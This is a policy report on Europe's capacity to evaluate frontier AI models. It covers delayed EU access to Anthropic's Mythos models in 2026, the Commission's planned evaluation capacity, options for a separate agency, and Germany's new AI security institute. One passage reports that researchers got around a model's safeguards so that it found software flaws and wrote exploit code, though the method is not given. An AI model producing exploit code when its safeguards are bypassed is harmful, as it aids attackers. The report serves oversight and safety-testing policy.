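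The EU could afford a body as large as the UK institute, though the AI Office's tender for safety testing comes to only about €3 million a year over three years, one twenty-fifth of the institute's budget. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the British figure includes salaries and the tender does not pay for the Office's own staff. The EU can also use Inspect without needing permission, and EuroHPC could reserve computing time for security work. Repeating the same tests for years costs almost nothing, provided that funding lasts longer than a three-year contract.

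The Commission would find it harder to copy the institute's pay and recruitment, because the EU has fixed salary grades and normally requires its staff to be EU citizens. An ordinary EU agency would have much the same staff rules. A contractor or a state-owned company could set its own salaries and hire British or American specialists, but whether an evaluator should be separate from the regulator depends on more than pay and hiring.

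Other advantages come from British circumstances. The institute serves one government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister directly. An EU body would report to the Commission and perhaps to 27 governments, which would not always agree on what to do about a dangerous model. The institute can also work with national intelligence services, such as GCHQ, that can tell it which attacks hostile states are attempting, whereas the EU has no equivalent agency.

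The institute has ties to American developers partly because several of its leaders used to work for them and partly because it started early. A new European body could recruit some people with similar backgrounds, but it would be asking for access in a year when the White House has already interrupted a close ally's access.

The EU has a larger market than Britain and, unlike Britain, the legal right to evaluate models offered there. Both advantages give developers a reason to cooperate that does not depend on goodwill. They help much less with a model that a developer sells only to American organisations, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

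## Europe's delayed access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute published its test results for the model the same month. No EU body was confirmed to have access to a Mythos model until September, when one received a model that was already a version behind. The episode is the most concrete evidence for the claim that a credible European testing body would get access sooner. But several other factors also delayed the EU's access, and a new institution could change only some of them.

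### Three kinds of access

A developer can grant three kinds of access to a model separately, though the public debate about Mythos treated them as one. Evaluation access lets an outside body test the model, as the UK institute does. Defensive access lets an organisation use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own software, which can take months of heavy use. Both usually require a version with some safeguards removed. Commercial access gives any paying customer the model with its safeguards in place.

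Having one kind of access does not provide the others. The UK institute can evaluate models that most British companies cannot buy. A bank with defensive access can fix its own systems, but it does not advise a government on what attackers could do with the model.

### The restricted release and Europe's requests

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general sale, so it offered the model only through Project Glasswing, which gives defenders a head start in repairing important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits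 for them.

Anthropic's choice of partners favoured software makers over governments. When it enlarged the programme in June, it picked organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Public agencies such as ENISA maintain little code of that kind.

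The US government also wanted to keep the group with access to Mythos small. At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

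By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to Mythos. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that at about the same time OpenAI began sharing a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 with the AI Office and with European companies and governments. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were also pressing for access to Mythos, because it had found flaws in software that European banks use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the Commission's digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the Commission would "ensure" access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

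Commission officials flew to San Francisco in the last week of May to ask for access in person. That weekend Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA spokesperson said the two sides were still working out the conditions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports. On 2 June, while those talks continued, Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing members in more than 15 countries.

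### The June launch and the American export order

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. ENISA was not yet one of those organisations.

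Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

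The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because the company's older and weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

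The order also applied to allies. The British government lobbied for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph source who said there was "zero chance" of one. The Commission opened its own talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, but ENISA had only been offered access. The order named only the two newer models, and Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early Glasswing members, including the security company Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview.

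On 26 June the US government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic announced the return of Mythos 5 on the same day, but it was still coordinating with the US government on access for Glasswing's international partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and harmful to safety work worldwide. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the suspension as the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had until then discussed only as a threat.

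### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Regnier's statement did not mention Mythos access for the AI Office.

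The Commission gave no details of the terms. The two sides had negotiated for months over how far ENISA could use the model, and ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September.

The agency's access is hard to classify. Anthropic had made the original offer through Glasswing, a defensive programme, but Regnier spoke of testing. It was not pre-deployment access, because Mythos 5 had been in use elsewhere for three months.

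Judging by Anthropic's standard conditions, the talks may have covered data storage. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the current version, organisations using Mythos models must by default let their data be stored for 30 days for safety monitoring. An agency looking for unrepaired flaws in European government systems would have good reason to worry about leaving a record of them with a foreign company.

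The UK institute was ahead of the EU on the first three models:

| Model and release date | UK AI Security Institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Tested it before release and had a newer version by May | No confirmed access |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Tested its safeguards in the weeks before release | Commercial access on the same terms as other customers |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | Was running it by late July | ENISA, confirmed on 10 September |
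| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time, so the last row does not reflect a general withdrawal from British testing.

### Where the 156 days went

ENISA's access came 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The delay had different causes at different times:

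| Period | Days | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 31 May | 54 | Anthropic had made no offer, and the White House opposed a wider release |
| 31 May to 12 June | 12 | ENISA and Anthropic had not agreed on terms |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 | The US export order |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | The terms were still open, and Anthropic was coordinating foreign access with the US government |

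The American export order accounts for only 18 days, or about 12%, of the delay. American influence lasted longer, since the White House had resisted new members in April and still had a say over foreign partners in July. That influence looks likely to continue, because the executive order of 2 June provides for a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner gets a model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A European testing body would not change this, since even Britain, with the best-known institute in the world, could not get an exemption.

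**Anthropic's own choices** explain much of the first 54 days, and a new institution might have helped with these. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and as little risk of leaks and bureaucracy as possible. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute and its "proven track record". Anthropic also named safety testers among its priorities for later Glasswing expansions, so a European institute could have applied as one.

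But the comparison with Britain cannot show how much the institute itself mattered, because Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States and the institute's industry contacts may also have mattered. OpenAI shared a model with the EU in May without waiting for Europe to build an institute, which is evidence against the theory that the lack of one explains the delay. Europe's capacity would not have stopped Anthropic from doing the same. A good institute therefore makes it easier for a developer to grant access, but the developer may still refuse for other reasons, as the British found with Mythos 5.1.

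**Secure arrangements in Europe.** A new institution could help most with this obstacle. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, cites a source close to the talks who said in early June that the priority was a framework to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. Terms remained unsettled for up to 84 days, not counting the export ban, though some of that time was probably spent waiting for Washington. A body with vetted staff, isolated computers and standing agreements with developers could have settled much of this before April. The evidence does not show that ENISA lacked a secure building. It may instead have lacked a contract, which an existing agency could also negotiate in advance.

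An established European institute would probably have been able to evaluate Mythos Preview in the spring. It would then have lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June along with everyone else, and might well not have been given access to Mythos 5.1.

### The legal route the EU did not need to use

On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models for evaluation, so The Next Web overstated the case in June when it wrote that the AI Act had no mechanism to make an American company share its most powerful model with European regulators. ENISA got access to Mythos 39 days later. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the Commission has not announced such a demand for Mythos.

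The Office would have had a reasonable legal argument, since Fable 5 is on sale in the EU and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic could answer that the version with fewer safeguards is different because it goes only to selected partners. Even if the Office won, it would get access only for evaluation, and could not use that power to let ENISA scan hospital software or to get a bank into Glasswing.

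Much of the European anger was about cyber defence. Banks wanted to find vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers did. A testing institute could have told them how dangerous the model was, but not which of their programs to repair. For that, they need their own access to the model for defensive use, which is the subject of the Commission's planned blueprint for structured access.

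## The planned EU evaluation capacity and the case for a full agency

The Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI on 7 July 2026. The plan includes three measures for testing and using frontier models, among them the blueprint for structured access and the EU evaluation capacity. Of the three, the evaluation capacity comes closest to a European security institute. The Commission intends to set it up through a call for applicants, so it needs no new law. A full EU agency would go further, with its own legal personality and a permanent mandate.

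### Three measures that are easy to confuse

The evaluation capacity would examine general-purpose AI models for large-scale risks. Under the European Commission's plan, it must cover cybersecurity and could cover other fields, such as biotechnology. Its staff would measure what a model can do and how well the developer's safeguards work, and would give early warning of new dangers.

The blueprint is a guidance document on how developers that restrict a powerful model can give European organisations access to it. It will set criteria for different kinds of users, such as national authorities, hospitals and security companies, and the precautions they have to take. It should also contain a contingency plan in case a developer or a foreign government cuts off access, as the United States did in June. It will not create new obligations for developers.

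The testing platform from ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will give defenders, including power companies, banks and public authorities, a secure place to try out AI tools on simulated networks before they use them on real ones. Participants bring their own access keys for the models and pay their own costs. A hospital therefore can't use the platform to try Mythos unless Anthropic has admitted it to its restricted programme.

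| | Evaluation capacity | Access blueprint | Testing platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How dangerous is the model, and do its safeguards work? | Who should get a restricted model, and on what terms? | Does the model help defenders with a particular job? |
| Responsible | The winner of a call | The Commission, with ENISA | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre |
| Main users | Developers and the AI Office | Developers and organisations seeking access | Critical infrastructure operators and public authorities |
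| Due | 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2026 |

Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations. That description fits the blueprint, which developers can ignore, but the evaluation capacity could add staff and equipment if the Commission pays for them.

### What the capacity can and cannot decide

The Commission states in the plan that the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. Such bodies check products against legal requirements and certify those that pass. Many medical devices, for example, can't be sold in the EU without such a certificate. The evaluation capacity will issue no certificates, so its results would not determine whether a model complies with the AI Act or can stay on the market. The AI Office will still make those decisions.

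The planned EU evaluation capacity would give developers the option of a European evaluator, but it would not create a public test that every model has to pass. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could suggest otherwise, because it states that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they reach the EU market, but the AI Act places that duty on the developer.

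The evaluation capacity would also have two clients with different interests. A developer could use its report to meet the Code of Practice's requirement for external testing, and the AI Office could use the same report to check up on the developer. Financial auditors face a similar tension because the companies they audit pay them, while investors and regulators rely on their opinions. The Action Plan does not settle who would pay for each evaluation. If most of the money came from developers, the capacity's staff could become reluctant to lose a large customer, so a fixed public budget would be safer.

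### The call has yet to appear

The Action Plan contains no budget for the capacity and no rules on who may apply. By late November 2026 the Commission did not appear to have opened the call. Its web page on the plan, updated on 24 November, still describes the evaluation work as yet to come. A week earlier the Commission had opened Horizon Europe calls worth €297 million. The 12 topics listed in the Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* include frontier AI with "safety by design", but no evaluation capacity.

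This leaves little time to meet the 2027 target. The November calls stay open for four months, so if the Commission opened one for the evaluation capacity in mid-January on the same schedule, bids would close in mid-May. Horizon Europe then allows up to eight months to sign a grant, so the winner might not start until January 2028. The Commission could move faster or use another funding programme, but it would have to decide soon. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* refers to having the capacity operational "by 2027", which is even more ambitious.

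The eligibility rules will matter as much as the budget. Most leading evaluators are outside the EU, so a call open only to European organisations would build local expertise but exclude the most experienced teams. A European organisation could instead lead a consortium with foreign partners, though governments might object to giving those partners sensitive results.

### Who is asking for more

Two texts from autumn 2026 strengthen the political case for public testing. On 16 November, two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, their central recommendation on this subject is that Europe expand its ability to evaluate AI "independently of the companies and non-European actors"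 that develop it. The two groups also want stronger testing for high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses, and a system for learning from failures and near misses. The statement's abstract does not specify which institution should do this work. A larger AI Office would be independent of developers, so it would meet the recommendation as well as an agency would.

The other text is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published in September. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened its senior experts, who include the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar and Yoshua Bengio. Its aims include robust public institutions and guaranteed access to frontier AI. Contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so Vestager's involvement is weak evidence that she supports any particular institution.

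The two members of the European Parliament who signed the open letter on verifying developers' claims were also asking for the capability to verify them. Several institutions could supply it, and the realistic options range from buying more outside help to founding an agency.

### More contracts with outside evaluators

The Commission could simply expand what it already does. News emerged in November 2026 that Capgemini, a French consulting company, would lead a consortium to assess the cyber risks of advanced models for the AI Office. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) lists its partners as the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. The consortium will model new threats, build tests and carry out assessments on demand. This work matches the cyber lot of the AI Office's 2025 safety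 tender, so the Office now has outside teams for two of the dangers that worry governments most.

Contracting is faster than legislating, and the Commission can replace a contractor that performs badly. But evaluators often have other clients. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium that assesses biological and chemical risks, describes its European contract as its second major government contract, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That experience is useful to the EU, but it also means that two governments depend on the same few specialists. The concern about Capgemini is more commercial, because it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including models from Google and Mistral AI.

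The AI Office is trying to manage such conflicts by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal in July to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an approach in which an evaluator should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts broadly welcomed the idea but asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence.

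The Office is also exploring "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. GovAI, a research organisation, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, have both published proposals. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on what such evaluators should see, what they may publish and how long they should wait before changing employers.

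Embedded evaluators could examine internal models long before release. Ordinary external tests would come too late to catch incidents like the two for which the AI Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which happened during testing. But evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may start to see problems as its staff do, which would make it harder for them to stay independent. The Office has asked about rotating evaluators and cooling-off periods, which are meant to address this risk.

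### A larger AI Office

The Commission could instead hire more testers itself. They would work beside the officials who write information requests and decide on fines, and could tell them within hours whether a developer's answer made technical sense. After a contract ended, the Office would also keep what they had learned.

To match the UK institute's technical staff of more than 100, the EU would need roughly 60 specialists on top of the 40 or so people in the AI safety unit. If each cost €150,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be €9 million a year, which is about as much as the whole 2025 safety tender but small by the standards of EU technology spending. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which calls for adequate resources, gives the Commission a basis for asking Parliament and the Council for the money.

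Money would not remove the obstacles that EU staff rules create. The Commission could reduce these obstacles by using temporary contracts and experts on loan from member states, but it would probably also need contractors.

### A wider mandate for ENISA

ENISA already has legal personality, a management board of member states and the Commission, and experience handling confidential information about software flaws. It also has access to Mythos 5 and two OpenAI models. Extending its mandate to evaluating frontier models would require amending its founding law, but not a new seat, director or administration.

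The Commission has moved part of the way without changing that law. Under its Action Plan, ENISA will help write the blueprint and run the testing platform. It will also publish guidance on AI-powered attacks, adapt the EU's vulnerability database to the speed at which AI finds vulnerabilities, and lead a campaign to secure open-source software. In addition, it will catalogue AI services for repairing flaws and update the EU's list of cybersecurity skills. The plan adds no posts for these tasks.

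None of them amounts to supervising models. The Commission explicitly separates testing an AI tool for defenders from evaluating a model's risks under the AI Act because, it says, the two require different skills and resources. An expanded ENISA would be well suited to testing models' hacking ability, but it would have to start almost from nothing on biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Adding that work would be much like creating a new agency within ENISA.

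### A new EU agency

In its June 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed something close to an agency, an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Parliament wanted it mainly to coordinate national authorities and monitor the developers of what the text called foundation models. The final compromise instead gave the Commission the powers over those models, and the Commission set up the Office within its own administration.

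An agency created now would have a different purpose, because the regulator already exists. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is the better precedent. The EU founded it in 2002, after the BSE ("mad cow") crisis damaged trust in official assurances about food. EFSA's scientists assess whether a substance is dangerous, and the Commission and member states decide what to do about it. An AI agency modelled on EFSA would test models and publish its findings, while the AI Office would keep the power to demand changes or impose fines.

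### The case for separating evaluator and regulator

Supporters of a separate agency can make an argument with three premises:

1. Experts are scarce, so Europe should bring them together in one place.
2. People trust test results more when they come from an independent body.
3. Developers share more with a body that can't fine them.

The scarcity of experts is the easiest premise to support. The UK institute shows what a large team of cyber specialists, biologists and engineers can do when they work together for years. Europe has spread its much smaller effort over the AI Office, ENISA, several consortia and national bodies. A single institution could also offer experts a more attractive career than a series of short contracts.

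But in its first years, an agency would recruit from the same small group of experts as the AI Office and the national institutes, including the one Germany plans to set up. The Office would still need some specialists of its own who understand the agency's reports well enough to defend a decision in court, so some duplication would be permanent. Thurnherr and colleagues found overlapping mandates between the AI Office and the UK institute, but those serve different governments, while an EU agency and the AI Office would overlap within the same jurisdiction. The shortage of experts is a good reason to pool them, but the evaluation capacity or a larger AI Office could do that too.

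**Independence** is a stronger reason, because the Commission has interests in the AI market. It supports a consortium building an open European model and wants to develop more European frontier systems. If the AI Office found an American model dangerous, the developer could accuse it of protecting European competitors, and the US government might treat the finding as a trade dispute. An agency with its own scientists and published methods would be harder to accuse of this bias.

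An agency would still face political pressure, because the Commission and the member states would sit on its board and control most of its budget, and several of those governments also back AI companies. The AI Office could gain some of the same credibility by publishing its test methods and letting the Scientific Panel review contested results. Legal separation helps most when the Commission would prefer a different answer, since a director with a fixed term is harder to overrule than a head of unit. It is hard to know how often that would happen, because the AI Office has not yet announced its first compulsory evaluation.

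**Disclosure** is the part of the argument most open to dispute. A company has reason to be careful with a regulator that can fine it, because anything it reveals could become evidence. The UK institute got early access to many models without any power to punish their developers. ENISA, which can't fine developers either, received access to Mythos 5, but the Commission has not announced the same access for the AI Office.

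Each of these examples has another explanation. Anthropic's offer to ENISA came through a programme for cyber defenders, for which a cybersecurity agency was a more natural partner than a regulator. OpenAI gave the AI Office a restricted model in May, when both sides knew the Office would gain the power to fine in August. The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, despite its friendly position.

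The AI Office also depends less on companies' goodwill, since it can compel access to models on the EU market. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and had to send formal requests. This is at least as strong an argument for having a regulator as it is evidence that companies hold back from one. The office's power to compel access is weakest before a model's release, when an agency that relied on trust would be most useful.

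The premise also depends on how much of the information reaches the AI Office. If the agency passed everything on, developers would have no more reason to confide in it than in the Office. If it passed on nothing, it might know that a company was breaking the law while the regulator did not. The planned evaluation capacity will face this problem from the start, because signatories of the Code of Practice must pass its reports on to the Office.

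Aviation offers a partial solution. EU law requires member states to have accident investigators who are independent of the aviation regulators and do not assign blame. The law restricts the use of sensitive material, such as witness statements and cockpit recordings, for purposes other than investigation, but the investigators publish their conclusions and issue safety recommendations. An AI evaluator could protect what a company's engineers told it in confidence and still report a dangerous capability to the AI Office. Such a rule would need an exception for immediate threats, and companies would want to know how broad the exception was. Lawmakers could write the rule for an agency, or the Commission could put a weaker version in the contract for the evaluation capacity.

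Food safety is a less encouraging comparison on this point. Companies give EFSA detailed studies because many products can't be authorised without them. The AI Act has no system of prior authorisation, so an AI agency modelled on EFSA would have EFSA's scientific role without its main source of information. The agency would need a legal right to obtain models, or would have to rely on the AI Office's existing powers.

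### How long an agency would take

The EU has rarely built a new body quickly. Three precedents in cybersecurity and financial supervision give a sense of the range:

| Body | Commission proposal | Law adopted | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | February 2003 | March 2004 | September 2005 |
| European Cybersecurity Competence Centre | September 2018 | May 2021 | Began managing its own budget in September 2024 |
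| Anti-Money Laundering Authority | July 2021 | May 2024 | July 2025, with direct supervision planned from 2028 |

An agency proposed in January 2027 would open in the summer of 2029 even if it were set up as quickly as ENISA, which took about two and a half years. If it took as long as the Competence Centre, it would not control its own budget until 2033. If AI cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate that the UK institute estimated in February 2026, they would double more than six times before an agency opened in 2029. A new agency would therefore come too late to fix the current shortage of testing.

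The EU could still create a full agency later. The Commission could design the evaluation capacity so that an agency could take over its staff, equipment and agreements with developers. By then, the Commission would have several years of evidence on whether developers cooperate with a separate evaluator and whether the AI Office uses its reports. If the EU started with an agency, it would have to settle those questions in legislation before anyone had tried the arrangement.

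### What EU law would allow

The EU has no general power to create agencies, so it needs a treaty basis for each one. The obvious candidate is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws for the internal market. The Council decides by qualified majority under this article, so a single government can't block the law.

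The Court of Justice approved this route in a case about ENISA. The United Kingdom argued that an agency giving expert advice did not harmonise any laws, and that the EU should have used the treaty's residual clause, now Article 352, which requires every member state to agree. The Court rejected the challenge in May 2006 (Case C-217/04), holding that the EU may create a body to support the application of harmonised rules as long as the body's tasks are closely linked to the subject of those rules.

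Most of a model-testing agency's work should meet that condition, because the AI Act harmonises the rules for general-purpose models and requires developers to evaluate the riskiest ones. The link to those rules would be weaker for a general warning service covering models that no one offers in the EU. An agency that spent much of its time on models restricted to American organisations, for example, would be more open to a legal challenge.

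**The Meroni doctrine** limits the decisions an agency can take. It comes from a 1958 case about the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. The Community's executive had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested the payments demanded from it and won. The Court ruled that the executive could delegate clearly defined powers under its supervision, but not wide discretion that amounted to making policy, nor powers it did not have itself.

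The Court has since applied the doctrine more flexibly. In 2014 it upheld a law that gave the European Securities and Markets Authority emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting on falling prices. The Court rejected the British government's argument that the law gave the agency too much discretion, because it set detailed conditions for a ban and courts could review each decision.

Under these rulings, an agency could run tests and publish the results. Lawmakers could probably also let it demand access to a model under precise conditions, such as a threshold for the computing power used to train it. A power to withdraw a model because its risks outweigh its benefits would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, since it would require a judgement about how much risk society should accept. It would be legally safer to leave that decision to the Commission and have the agency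 advise it. Meroni is therefore a small obstacle for supporters of a separate evaluator, who already want to keep testing apart from punishment, and a bigger one for anyone who wants a single agency to replace the AI Office.

The same doctrine applies to contractors. Capgemini's consortium can test a model and recommend a conclusion, but the AI Office has to decide for itself whether the developer broke the law. It therefore needs enough technical staff to question its contractors' findings, however much testing it outsources.

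A separate limit is that the treaties leave national security to the member states, but this does not exclude the EU from all security-related testing. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the Court held that EU law applies when governments require telecom companies to hand over data, even if they invoke national security. By the same reasoning, the EU should be able to regulate how AI companies test their models even when intelligence services have an interest in the results.

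An EU agency would depend on governments to share what their security services know about current attacks. Some would share more than others, and many would insist that the agency's staff hold national security clearances. For defence, the Commission has chosen to work directly with governments. Under the Action Plan, it will set up a working group with the member states, ENISA and the European Defence Agency on the risks of using frontier models in military and dual-use systems.

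## Germany's AI security institute: national bodies or a European one

Germany opened its own AI security institute while the Commission was still preparing its call for an evaluation capacity. The National Security Council, a committee of ministers that the chancellor chairs, approved the institute on 8 June 2026, and it started work in Berlin on 31 August. If other member states follow, Europe could end up with several small institutes asking the same American companies for access. Otherwise, most member states will depend on what Germany, France or the Commission decides to share.

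### A virtual institute in Berlin

AISI Deutschland, as the government calls it, began as a "virtual" body that draws on two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy networks, handles safety, which roughly concerns the risk that a model itself behaves harmfully. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for the institute. It opened without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

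The German institute's staff are to test advanced models, analyse their effects on security and advise the federal government. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) adds a less common task, reviewing the laws that would apply in a crisis. The institute has no regulatory powers.

The government wants to expand the institute's capacity and range of subjects in a second phase. But in late October it told parliament that it had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

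The institute's permanent location is also undecided. Saarland, which wants it in Saarbrücken, offered to pay its rent for a time, and Munich, Darmstadt and Dresden had supporters too. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) favours keeping it in Berlin, because its main job will be advising ministries. Germany moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. The 27 EU governments would probably compete in the same way to host an EU agency.

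### How broad the mandate should be

The Council's decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity. In August, the digital ministry gave broader reasons for the institute, citing recent AI incidents and the growing risk of losing control of capable models (*Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks*, 2026).

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants the institute to study four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Its paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) would exclude labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. But researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing as well, according to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From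 Other Countries* (2026).

Some of Bitkom's members would rather not have another body examining how they treat consumers. Bitkom's narrower list is still the better one for a new institute with few staff, since other authorities already handle the subjects it excludes. A settled mandate would also help the institute get access to unreleased models. Pralle and colleagues point out that a developer deciding whether to share such a model needs to know whether its scientific partner could later become a regulator.

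They also argue that the institute should not limit itself to the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Some specialised models could be just as dangerous. Genome language models, for example, learn from DNA sequences and could help someone design a pathogen. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models might not cover such a system, so a national institute could fill the gap.

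### Pay, money and the case for a state-owned company

Most German proposals would give the institute €60 million to €75 million a year, close to the budget of its British counterpart. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. €75 million is more than eight times the total value of the AI Office's 2025 safety tender. Bitkom would release the money in stages as the institute recruits people with strong technical reputations, so that Germany would not end up with an expensive but mediocre institute if recruitment failed.

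Germany's usual pay rules would make that search difficult. Under the *Besserstellungsverbot*, a ban on preferential treatment, organisations that depend on federal money may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Both Bitkom and Pralle et al. therefore suggest setting up the institute as a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government.

The institute would follow the example of SPRIND, a federal company that funds high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND exceed the pay limit on its own authority when it has compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry up to 30% of its annual federal allocation into later years. Under the same rule, an institute with a budget of €75 million could keep up to €22.5 million for an AI model that appears in January instead of having to spend it by December.

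Parliament would have to grant these freedoms by law even if the institute were a GmbH. Bitkom suggests that the cabinet set up the company quickly, with a law on pay and access to classified material to follow. The KIRA Center, a think tank that works on AI risks, had sent the government much the same proposal in March 2025, according to the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026). The company would not be fully independent, because the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint its director and could issue instructions.

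### Why developers might hold back

BNetzA provides half of the institute's initial expertise and is also Germany's central authority for enforcing the AI Act. On 11 June, three days after the Security Council's decision, the Bundestag was due to pass the law giving BNetzA that role, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The bill published by the Bundestag provides for about 33 BNetzA posts for this work. BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security.

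Pralle and colleagues describe how this could discourage a developer from sharing information. Suppose a company voluntarily shows the institute that testers can get around the safeguards of an unreleased model, and BNetzA officials learn of it. BNetzA can't fine the company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, but the AI Act lets it ask the Commission to use its powers if BNetzA needs this for its own supervisory work. The Commission could then send the company a formal request for information.

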